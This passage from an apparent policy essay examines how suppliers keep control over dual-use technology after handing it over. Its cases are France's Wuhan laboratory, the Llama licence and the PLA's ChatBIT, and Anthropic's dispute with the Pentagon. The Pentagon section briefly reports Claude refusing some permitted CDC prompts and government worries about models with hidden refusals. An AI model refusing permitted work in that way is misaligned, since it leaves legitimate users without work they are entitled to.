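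In about 2010 Mérieux, by then co-president of the joint committee, complained to the government about incompetent French officials, poor training for the Chinese staff and an unfinished review of China's safety documents. He warned of a "serious biological accident" and threatened to resign. A foreign ministry official broadly accepted the complaints, but concluded that the slow agencies needed a reminder of the project's political importance. Mérieux stayed, several civil servants left, and the warnings ended up speeding up the project.

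### Fifty scientists and one adviser

French firms designed the building and its containment systems, and a Chinese contractor did the main construction. China's national accreditation service approved the laboratory on 13 January 2017, and French Prime Minister Bernard Cazeneuve attended the inauguration on 23 February. Officials told Laske and Massey that France lost all control once certification passed to the Chinese authorities.

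At the laboratory's accreditation ceremony, French Prime Minister Bernard Cazeneuve promised French expertise on safety and one million euros a year for five years (*Discours de M. Bernard Cazeneuve, Premier ministre à la cérémonie d'accréditation*, 2017). He had asked Inserm, France's medical research institute, to draw up a joint programme for the committee to discuss that spring. But according to the dates Laske and Massey give, the committee never held that meeting.

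The figure of fifty comes from an interview in Inserm's magazine, Science&Santé (2017), in which Raoul said that the cooperation should involve about fifty French scientists under Inserm's direction. Laske and Massey describe these as some fifty positions at the Wuhan facility and say that no French researcher had filled any of them. Raoul's wording could also have covered scientists who stayed in France. Either way, the programme did not happen. Raoul also said that China's national policy would determine the laboratory's final programme, which is hard to reconcile with the 2004 agreement's promise that France would help set it.

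Raoul was blunter in 2020, telling Le Monde that there were no French researchers in the laboratory and that he had "no idea how it operates". He had visited several times but had never seen it running, and he sat on a scientific council at the institute that, as far as he knew, had never met. Nine Chinese researchers did train in the Lyon laboratory, for three weeks each. In January 2018 American diplomats reported that the Wuhan laboratory had a serious shortage of trained staff.

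France also contributed to this. Roselyne Bachelot, a former French health minister, told Laske and Massey that it still had to be established whether China had pushed France out or France had lost interest. Inserm, the health authorities and the government's security secretariat all refused China's repeated requests for virus strains from Lyon. Yves Lévy, who replaced Mérieux on the committee, would not agree to new technical help without monitoring. These refusals were sensible, because nobody can recall a strain once it has been sent, but they also gave China less reason to keep cooperating.

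### What France could still say

In May 2020 a member of parliament, Nicolas Dupont-Aignan, asked the government whether the laboratory met the international standards that the agreement required. In an answer published in January 2021 in the Assemblée nationale's *Accord franco-chinois du 9 octobre 2004*, the ministry replied that a French technical expert had worked with the institute since 2017 to help it reach those standards, but did not say whether it had reached them. The ministry added that treaty law obliged both countries to respect the agreement in full and that France raised the subject in its talks with China.

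One French adviser was there, which is more than Raoul's remark suggests, but it is unclear how much that person could see. Le Monde reports that a doctor sent by the foreign ministry to check the laboratory's procedures, probably the same person, declined to say which parts he had access to. He arrived during a trial period when the laboratory ran without viruses.

The French ambassador, Laurent Bili, relied on the adviser's presence when he testified under oath in November 2020. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Laurent Bili, ambassadeur de France en Chine* (2020), he said that nothing supported the suspicions about the laboratory, and that if China were doing weapons work it would not choose a site with a foreign partner. This argument has some merit, since Iraq kept production at its own plants and Israel hid its plutonium work from visitors. But it gets weaker as the partner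 sees less, and Iraq did use a university as a front.

There is no published evidence that anyone used the French-built laboratory for weapons, but there are allegations about the wider institute. In January 2021 the US State Department said that the institute had done secret research for the Chinese military since at least 2017, but released no proof. The Bush School's *Muddy Waters* (2024) discusses a conclusion by the House Intelligence Committee that research in Wuhan could be part of a military biological weapons programme. *Animal spillover?* (Carlson, 2026) reports that scientists and officials were still disputing in July 2026 whether the COVID-19 pandemic began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident in Wuhan. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2025) keeps both explanations open because it lacks much of the information needed to judge them.

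Neither an accident, if there was one, nor France's lack of knowledge about the laboratory would show that China had broken a promise of peaceful use. An accident would be a failure of safety. However, China appears to have let the joint committee and the scientific programme lapse, and France appears to be partly responsible. Both were commitments in themselves, and France was supposed to learn through them whether China was keeping its other commitments. The WHO has also been unable to get information. Its director-general said that China had not provided information on the work done and the biosafety conditions at Wuhan's laboratories despite repeated requests, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*.

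France might have known more about the laboratory's work if it had made each stage of its help conditional on access. Before the building was finished, it could have withheld the containment systems until French scientists had posts there and the committee had a fixed right of entry. China might then have bought elsewhere or built more slowly by itself. After the handover in 2015, France had little left to offer except strains and advice, and its officials had by then concluded that sending the strains was unsafe.

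## Meta's Llama licence and its use by Chinese military researchers

France lost most of its influence over the Wuhan laboratory once it had handed over the building. The American company Meta loses its influence over a Llama model as soon as it publishes the weights, after which it has only the licence to rely on. The Llama licences forbid military use, but in 2024 a team that included Chinese military researchers described an intelligence tool they had made from a Llama model.

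### How the promise is attached

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 under the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, which lets users run, copy and modify the model free of charge. The licence makes Meta's acceptable-use policy part of the contract, and users accept both by clicking a button or by using or distributing any part of the model.

Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* bans uses related to "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", along with weapons development. Users also promise not to let others use the model in these ways. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, must include a copy of the licence, so that the next recipient makes the same promise.

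The policy lists military use among activities that risk death or injury, so an army that used Llama only to translate contracts might claim that nobody was at risk. The more natural reading is that Meta treats all military use as risky. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, which covered the first LLaMA model in early 2023, simply ruled out "military purposes".

The licence gives Meta far fewer ways to check how its models are used than a nuclear supply contract gives a supplier. Meta has no right to inspect and receives no reports from users on what they do with the models. People who download Llama 2 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, have to leave contact details, but Meta cannot tell who copies the files afterwards. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta says that it cannot see what people type into a downloaded model or what the model answers. It relies on other people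 to notice violations and report them by email.

### What Meta could do about a breach

If a user breaks any term, Meta may end the licence, and the user must then "delete and cease use" of the model. This is the licence's equivalent of a right of return, and it is as weak as a demand to return a microbial culture. If the user ignores it, Meta can only sue, and the licence requires all disputes to be heard in California courts.

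Meta could sue for breach of contract or for copyright infringement. A copyright claim would be more useful, because copyright binds people who never agreed to the licence. But it is doubtful that copyright protects model weights. American copyright protects what a human author creates, and a computer calculates the weights during training. No court has settled the question, and Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, think protection is unlikely.

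A contract can be enforceable even when copyright does not protect the material it covers. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) cites the American case *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, in which a company sold telephone listings on a disc. Copyright did not protect the listings, but the court still held the buyer to the licence that came with them. The paper is about data for training AI models, but the same reasoning could apply to model weights. However, a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and Chae and colleagues note that American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

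Whether Meta has a claim therefore depends partly on how the user got the file:

| How the user got the weights | Contract claim | Copyright claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked "I Accept" | Strong | Only if weights have copyright |
| From someone else, with the licence attached | Arguable, since the licence treats use as acceptance | Only if weights have copyright |
| From someone else, without the licence | Weak | Only if weights have copyright |

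Even with a strong claim, Meta might gain little by suing. Damages for breach of contract normally compensate for a loss, and Meta would struggle to show that it lost anything on a model it gave away. An order to stop using the model would be more useful, but a Californian court cannot enforce one in Beijing.

### ChatBIT

In June 2024 a Chinese defence journal published *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a paper by six researchers about a model called ChatBIT. The researchers wanted a model that could answer questions about open-source intelligence, information gathered from public sources. Two of the six worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The others were at two Beijing universities, and a grant from the Beijing Natural Science Foundation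 supported the work. A supplier that vetted its users might have seen only a university project with ordinary science funding.

The team collected about 100,000 military dialogue records online and used them for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. They then compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another fine-tuned version of Llama. On military questions, ChatBIT scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on four measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. The higher scores are unsurprising because ChatBIT was trained on military dialogues, and similar wording is a poor guide to whether an answer would help an intelligence officer.

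Reuters first reported the story on 1 November 2024, according to GZERO Media. The same day, the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, published *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, an analysis by its China specialist Sunny Cheung (2024). Reuters wrote that ChatBIT had beaten models "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's GPT-4. Cheung makes clear that the 90% figure described Vicuna, the model ChatBIT was compared with, so it does not measure ChatBIT against GPT-4.

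Accounts differ on which Llama model the team used. Reuters named Llama 2 13B, a version with 13 billion weights, while the paper's abstract gives the name only as "LLaMA-13B", which could also mean the first model. Meta banned military use of both, but which one the team used matters for whether anyone agreed to that ban. Meta gave the first LLaMA only to researchers it approved, and copies leaked online within about a week. Nobody outside the team has shown how the team got the file or whether anyone accepted a licence.

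It is also unknown whether the PLA ever used ChatBIT. According to the full Reuters report, which the Ghanaian Times reprinted as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, the researchers did not say whether the model had entered service. Reuters could not confirm what the model could do, and neither China's defence ministry nor the researchers replied to questions. The paper mentioned strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as future uses. According to Cheung, the academy's experts argued from the results that ChatBIT was ready for deployment, but researchers often say this of their own prototypes.

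Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A Meta spokesperson called the role of one outdated model "irrelevant", given how much China was investing in AI. As far as Reuters reported, Meta did not say that it would end anyone's licence or go to court.

Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, questioned what the team had achieved, since 100,000 dialogue records were "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens (word fragments) used to train most large models. This comparison seems misplaced, because the team started with a model that Meta had already trained on about a trillion tokens, by Cheung's figure. Fine-tuning such a model needs far less data than training one, so the small number of records suggests how much of the work Meta had done for the team.

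There were other projects like ChatBIT. Cheung describes a paper in which researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state defence company, used Llama 2 to help choose settings for jamming enemy radar. In simulation, the scores for their jamming strategies rose by about 25 to 31 per cent. Researchers linked to the arms maker Norinco studied using Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises. Chinese police researchers have also examined using Llama to sort reports and crime records.

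Outsiders know about all of these cases because the researchers named the model in published papers, so they are a minimum count. Recorded Future, an American security company, judges it very likely in *Artificial Eyes* that Chinese military intelligence work draws on models from Meta and other foreign developers as well as Chinese ones.

### An exception for the American military

On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American defence and national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, listed partners including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle, for example, was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Scale AI was fine-tuning it for missions such as "planning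 operations and identifying adversaries’ vulnerabilities", which is at least as military as any use of ChatBIT had been.

Meta made the same exception for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to NDTV's *Meta Opens Its AI Models To US Defence Agencies And Contractors*. Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, thought the announcement was probably not a response to the ChatBIT story, because Meta could hardly have arranged so many partnerships in the few days between them. But Meyer thought Meta was partly trying to head off the kind of reaction in Washington that followed the story.

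Assaad (2024), in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software*, wrote that the decision appeared to contravene Meta's own policy. There is probably no legal contradiction, since a licensor may give one user more permission than the rest, and Meta invites government agencies to ask for exceptions case by case. However, Clegg's announcement didn't mention the ban on military use, and Meta kept the ban in the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* in 2025. Someone who read only the ban would not know that Meta had approved military work for five governments.

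The ban now effectively covers only military use without Meta's consent. Here the supplier changed what it allowed, whereas in India's case the recipient stretched the meaning of "peaceful" after the transfer. Washington had also treated nuclear explosions differently depending on who set them off. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, treats Meta's change as a sign of how hard it is to hold companies to account for the military use of AI.

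Meta can reasonably answer that export controls also treat allies and rivals differently, and Clegg argued openly that American models should become the world's standard, ahead of China's. But a researcher in any country might respect a ban on all military use on principle. With exceptions for five allied governments, the ban is closer to a statement of whose side Meta is on, which researchers at a Chinese military academy have no reason to respect.

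### Do the terms travel with the model?

Meta's licence reaches later users only if each person who passes on the model also passes on the terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how often licence terms are kept when programmers build software with a published model. It covered machine-learning licences as a group, which have use restrictions and include Meta's.

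The researchers collected records of about 1.6 million models and 365,000 datasets on Hugging Face up to April 2025. They took the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched for their names in Python code on the code-sharing site GitHub. To exclude passing mentions, they checked that the code ran the model, which left 6,999 models in about 136,000 software repositories. They then used a scanning tool to identify each repository's licences and compared these with those of the models it used.

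When a model had a machine-learning licence, only 0.4 per cent of the repositories using it kept a licence of that kind. Nearly all the others had ordinary permissive software licences, which let anyone use the code for any purpose. Across all types of licence, the researchers found violations in 128,568 of the 362,424 links between a model and a repository (35.5 per cent). In about 85 per cent of the violations, permissive terms had replaced machine-learning ones.

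The second figure depends heavily on what counts as a violation. The rate was 3.2 per cent with the European Commission's table of compatible licences and 1.1 per cent with a table from an earlier study. Jewitt and colleagues argue that those tables miss the duties in machine-learning licences, including bans on military use. That is true, but their own count may be too high. A program can run Llama without containing its weights, by fetching them from Hugging Face. Meta's licence requires people who distribute the model to include a copy of the terms, and it is arguable whether sharing only such a program counts as distributing the model. Leaving out the terms does less harm if each new user must accept them on Hugging Face.

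The audit also depends on labels that developers chose themselves, some of which will be wrong. More importantly, it measures whether licence terms are passed on, not what anyone did with the models. It would count a student's harmless recipe chatbot published under the wrong licence as a violation, but would miss a military system that never appeared on GitHub. The researchers found that 86.4 per cent of the conflicts could be fixed by choosing a different licence, which suggests carelessness more than a wish to escape the terms.

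Still, the 0.4 per cent is a problem for any developer that relies on its licence. A contract binds people who had fair notice of it, and most programmers who start from one of these repositories would see only a permissive licence. A popular model can pass between thousands of people without any of them meaning to break a promise, whereas Norway's heavy water reached India after two intermediaries broke theirs.

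### Policies without a licence behind them

Most open-weight models don't have a use policy. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found a use policy for 106 of them (21.2 per cent). Almost all had a model card, which is the developer's description of the model, and 85 per cent had an explicit licence. But 61.4 per cent used permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0.

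A use policy published alongside a permissive licence may have no legal force. Apache 2.0 gives everyone broad rights to use and change the work, and users do not have to accept it first. Chae and colleagues argue that these terms rule out a ban on particular uses. The Chinese company Alibaba takes roughly this approach of pairing a policy with a permissive licence for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2 per cent of the sample. Its website has a usage policy, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it, so a user could easily never learn that it exists.

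Model cards don't fill the gap because they inform users without binding them, and their safety information is often vague. Many include a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" but don't describe what the developer tested or how the model failed. Widely used models were no better documented than obscure ones, so popularity doesn't seem to push developers to disclose more.

Chae and colleagues propose a licence based on Apache 2.0, with a use policy attached as part of the contract and extra steps on the download page where users must acknowledge the terms. They also want communities to report misuse and hosting sites to remove models linked to it. These changes would help Meta or Google against a company that claimed it had never seen the terms, but would do little about a project like ChatBIT, whose makers already had their own copy of Llama. Chae and colleagues accept that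 violations would still be hard to detect and cross-border lawsuits difficult.

### The case for licences on open weights

Cheung calls Llama's restrictions "paper tigers" and blames a trust-based approach to releasing technology. Defenders of open weights can answer that a licence can be useful even if it does not stop an army, because it still restrains companies that a court can reach. An American contractor has assets and lawyers, and it sells to a government that would not want a supplier in a licensing dispute. Meta's announcement of November 2024 is some evidence for this, because an exception for Lockheed Martin was worth making only if the ban might have deterred the company. However, the licence worked best on the users Meta was least worried about.

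Chae and colleagues point out that a use policy can also shape what a community expects of its members, even when nobody can sue to enforce it. Because Meta's policy prohibited military use, the company could call the PLA's work unauthorised. In Washington, however, much of the blame fell on Meta's decision to publish its models. Meyer reports that Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, cited ChatBIT as a reason for export controls on American AI.

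The strongest argument is that a refusal by Meta would now do little to hinder the Chinese military. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that it claimed could match leading closed ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* uses R1 to argue that one country's restrictions can no longer contain such models. The PLA soon began adopting DeepSeek's models, according to procurement documents that Cheung and Lau (2025) describe in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Meta's claim that an old version of Llama was irrelevant is therefore more convincing a year later than it was at the time, when researchers in several Chinese defence institutions had chosen Llama over the alternatives.

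This is a good reason to doubt that closing Llama would have held China back for long. But it isn't evidence that the licence works, since if the PLA lost interest in Llama, it was because it had something else to use.

### American companies and Chinese models

A licence also has less influence over companies that obey the law when they can use a rival supplier's model instead. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*. The committees' Republican chairmen found that American companies already used Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use was hard to track. They attributed the models' popularity to their cost, easy customisation and performance close to the best available, and concluded that no American open-weight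 model matched them on all three.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports figures that the companies gave investigators. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no commercial agreement with them.

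An American licence should have most effect on companies like Airbnb and DoorDash, and nobody suggests that they wanted a model for military work. But if they can choose a capable model with almost no conditions, they don't need to accept anyone's restrictions. A company that wants to do something Meta forbids can make the same choice. Each new permissively licensed model of similar quality reduces what Meta can achieve with its terms, whoever publishes it.

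The Chinese developers have little leverage over their American users either. At most they could stop publishing new versions or start charging for them, and the committees warn that the "monetization phase has begun". DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen compare the situation with the Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment that American networks spent years and billions of dollars removing. The comparison is loose, since a company can keep running a downloaded model if its developer disappears. The committees also worry that ordinary testing may miss hidden differences in how the models behave.

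Developers of open-weight models have no common rules like those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The committees' first recommendation is to build American models that can compete with the Chinese ones. If those models must compete on flexibility as well as price, their developers will be under pressure to attach fewer licence conditions than Meta does.

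## Anthropic's contract limits and the Pentagon

Chinese military researchers used Llama without asking Meta. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, accepted limits set by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. It worked under them for about two years and then demanded that the company drop them. When Anthropic refused in February 2026, the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude and labelled the company a risk to national security. Anthropic sued in two courts, won in one and lost in the other.

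### Two bans in a contract

Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the lawsuits, sets out the facts at length in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other contractors' platforms. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

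The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it always banned "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare", which broadly means letting software choose and attack targets without a human decision.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban. It could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, or change or shut down a deployed model. Claude Gov gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores. Norway knew as little about its heavy water once Dimona had started up, though it at least had a written right to inspect. Anthropic's only lasting leverage over the Pentagon was that no one else could train the next version of Claude.

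### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. It told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, instructed the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

This clause replaces the supplier's list of forbidden uses with the law. The advantage is that elected legislators make the law, whereas a company can rewrite its policy at will, as Meta in effect did for five allied governments. The drawback is that the recipient decides first what the words cover, as Canada found with "peaceful purposes only". If a surveillance programme is secret, it may be years before a court can rule on whether the recipient was right.

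On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but demanded that it accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep dangerous suppliers out of government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later remarked that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

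Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end "any commercial activity" with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and within days the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

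The negotiations had not quite ended. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary whose four-page memorandum justified the designation, emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Reliability and command

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The Pentagon argues that the law and elected officials, not a company's terms of service, should settle how the armed forces use a tool. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier of critical software creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

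Anthropic justified its two bans differently. It said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it said AI makes possible things that existing law did not anticipate. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess how the Pentagon conducts operations.

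The reliability argument is the better of the two for a supplier to make, because a manufacturer knows things about its product that a buyer doesn't. The Pentagon could reply that it tests each Claude model itself before using it. On surveillance, Anthropic was saying that the law is inadequate, and the Pentagon could fairly answer that Congress should change it. But a company doesn't need to win either argument to decline a sale. The Pentagon's case for civilian control is a good reason for it to buy from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

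To justify the designation, the government had to show that Claude itself was dangerous to rely on. Michael's memorandum claimed that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later retreated from this claim, because Anthropic has no access to a deployed model, and argued instead that the company could secretly build its own moral judgements into the next version before delivering it.

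There is a little evidence that a supplier's choices can hinder a user's work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody suggested malice.

The Pentagon put more weight on two other incidents. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to either ban. If so, the proposal was impractical for a military in combat. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's account of the appeal ruling, media reports in the record identified the operation as the January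 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it.

A company could sign an "any lawful use" clause and still train its next model to refuse certain orders, so the clause would not remove the risk of hidden limits. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only the argument that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

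### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws, and each sends challenges to a different court. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add a function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
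| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Decision | For Anthropic on nearly all claims, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No |

Lin had already suspended the government's measures in March while the case continued. In August she ruled that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a risk. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps, and that the record did not describe what milder measures it had considered. The government had not given Anthropic a hearing before acting, and had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but not that it may use "the empty invocation of national security" to punish critics.

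The ruling also covered Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which went well beyond what the 2010 law allows. The Justice Department itself had told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, on a law firm's website.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in an active military conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao formed the majority in September, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

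Katsas's opinion depended on the word "manipulate", which he took to mean skilfully operating or controlling something. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and it might do so in a way that denied the Pentagon a function it wanted. Katsas accepted that the company's intentions were noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic could not reach deployed models, but this did not help its case because the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

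This reasoning creates a problem for any supplier that wants its limits to last. Anthropic controlled the next version of Claude, which its customer would need later, just as Tarapur's supplier controlled the enriched uranium the plant would need. Katsas treated that control as the source of the security risk.

Henderson argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". She thought the law was aimed at "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", and that a company that openly states its terms and keeps to them is not doing this. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Kevin Frazier (2026) supports her from the law's history, criticising the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The majority's best textual point is that Congress wrote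 "any person" in 2018 where the 2010 law had "an adversary". That widens who can pose a risk, but it has little bearing on whether an open contract term is a form of manipulation. Henderson's reading seems more natural.

Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 definition, so the two rulings conflict on free speech but not on the statutes. In the passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree to Contract Terms* (2026), Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon had kept expanding its business with the company and acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Lin replied in kind that the bans had also been in place for two years without trouble, and concluded that the public dispute had made the difference.

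Amodei refused the term and criticised the government in the same public statement, so the timing doesn't show which one prompted the response. Michael's memorandum cites both, saying that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms and rose further when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The break probably wouldn't have happened without the refusal, since the Pentagon had tolerated the company's views until then. The severity of the response is harder to explain by the refusal alone, because Michael was still trading drafts a day after Hegseth had formally declared the company a threat.

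### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and complained that an American company had received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations. The Pentagon declined to comment. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were among those who backed the request.

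By 20 November, the D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it would probably agree to, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a thin basis for a forecast. Until the court acts, the designation under the 2018 law stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

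### Rivals who sell without the limits

Unlike Israel, which broke its assurances in secret, the Pentagon said openly that it would not accept the limits. Nobody outside the government can confirm that it kept to the bans while they were in force, because Anthropic could not see how it used Claude. But a customer planning to break the bans secretly would have had no need to fight over their wording. The Pentagon fought hard, which suggests that it expected to be bound by what it signed. A written limit can therefore restrain an organisation that has lawyers and must account for its budget, even when the supplier cannot check.

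A supplier's contract limit restrains an organisation much less if the organisation can sign with someone else. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Hegseth's January instruction required the "any lawful use" clause in every new AI contract, so OpenAI presumably accepted it in some form. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer", which seems to mean technical safeguards. Amodei called this "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained, but he was describing a rival that had just taken his company's place.

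The Pentagon could also run open-weight models from Meta or OpenAI without negotiating. Anthropic could withhold its own model from the Pentagon, but it could not keep AI out of surveillance or weapons.

A supplier can offset strict terms by offering something its rivals lack, as the United States did with a loan at Tarapur. Anthropic's inducement was the quality of its models. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and in April, weeks after the designation, White House officials were talking with Amodei about working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. A supplier with a clear technical lead can insist on its terms for longer than others can, though probably only until a rival catches up.

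AI companies would find it harder than the nuclear exporters did to use common rules to keep competitors from undercutting one another. The nuclear suppliers were governments or had government backing, whereas here the government is the customer that wants the limits removed. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in their personal capacities.

The government also made refusal expensive. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most about $100 million a year. The company told Lin's court that the government's full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times as much. That estimate is the company's own, and Lin's rulings have since blocked the widest measures. Still, any supplier considering a similar ban now has to consider that it could lose business with every military contractor as well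 as the contract itself. Henderson warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic could also "risk being designated a national security threat" if it objects to one of the Secretary's demands.

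## Access to AI models through services their developers run

Anthropic could not monitor or stop the Pentagon's use of Claude, because the models ran on systems it could not reach. Most of its other customers use Claude as a service, so the company can monitor their use and stop it. Suppliers of dual-use goods have seldom had that much control after delivery. The closest earlier case is a weather-forecasting supercomputer that India bought from the United States in the late 1980s, which stayed under American security until 1994.

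### A weather computer under American security

India wanted at least two supercomputers to predict the summer monsoon. The machines could also help design nuclear weapons, and some Americans feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, negotiators were deadlocked for a year before they tentatively agreed in December 1986 on safeguards for one $15 million machine.

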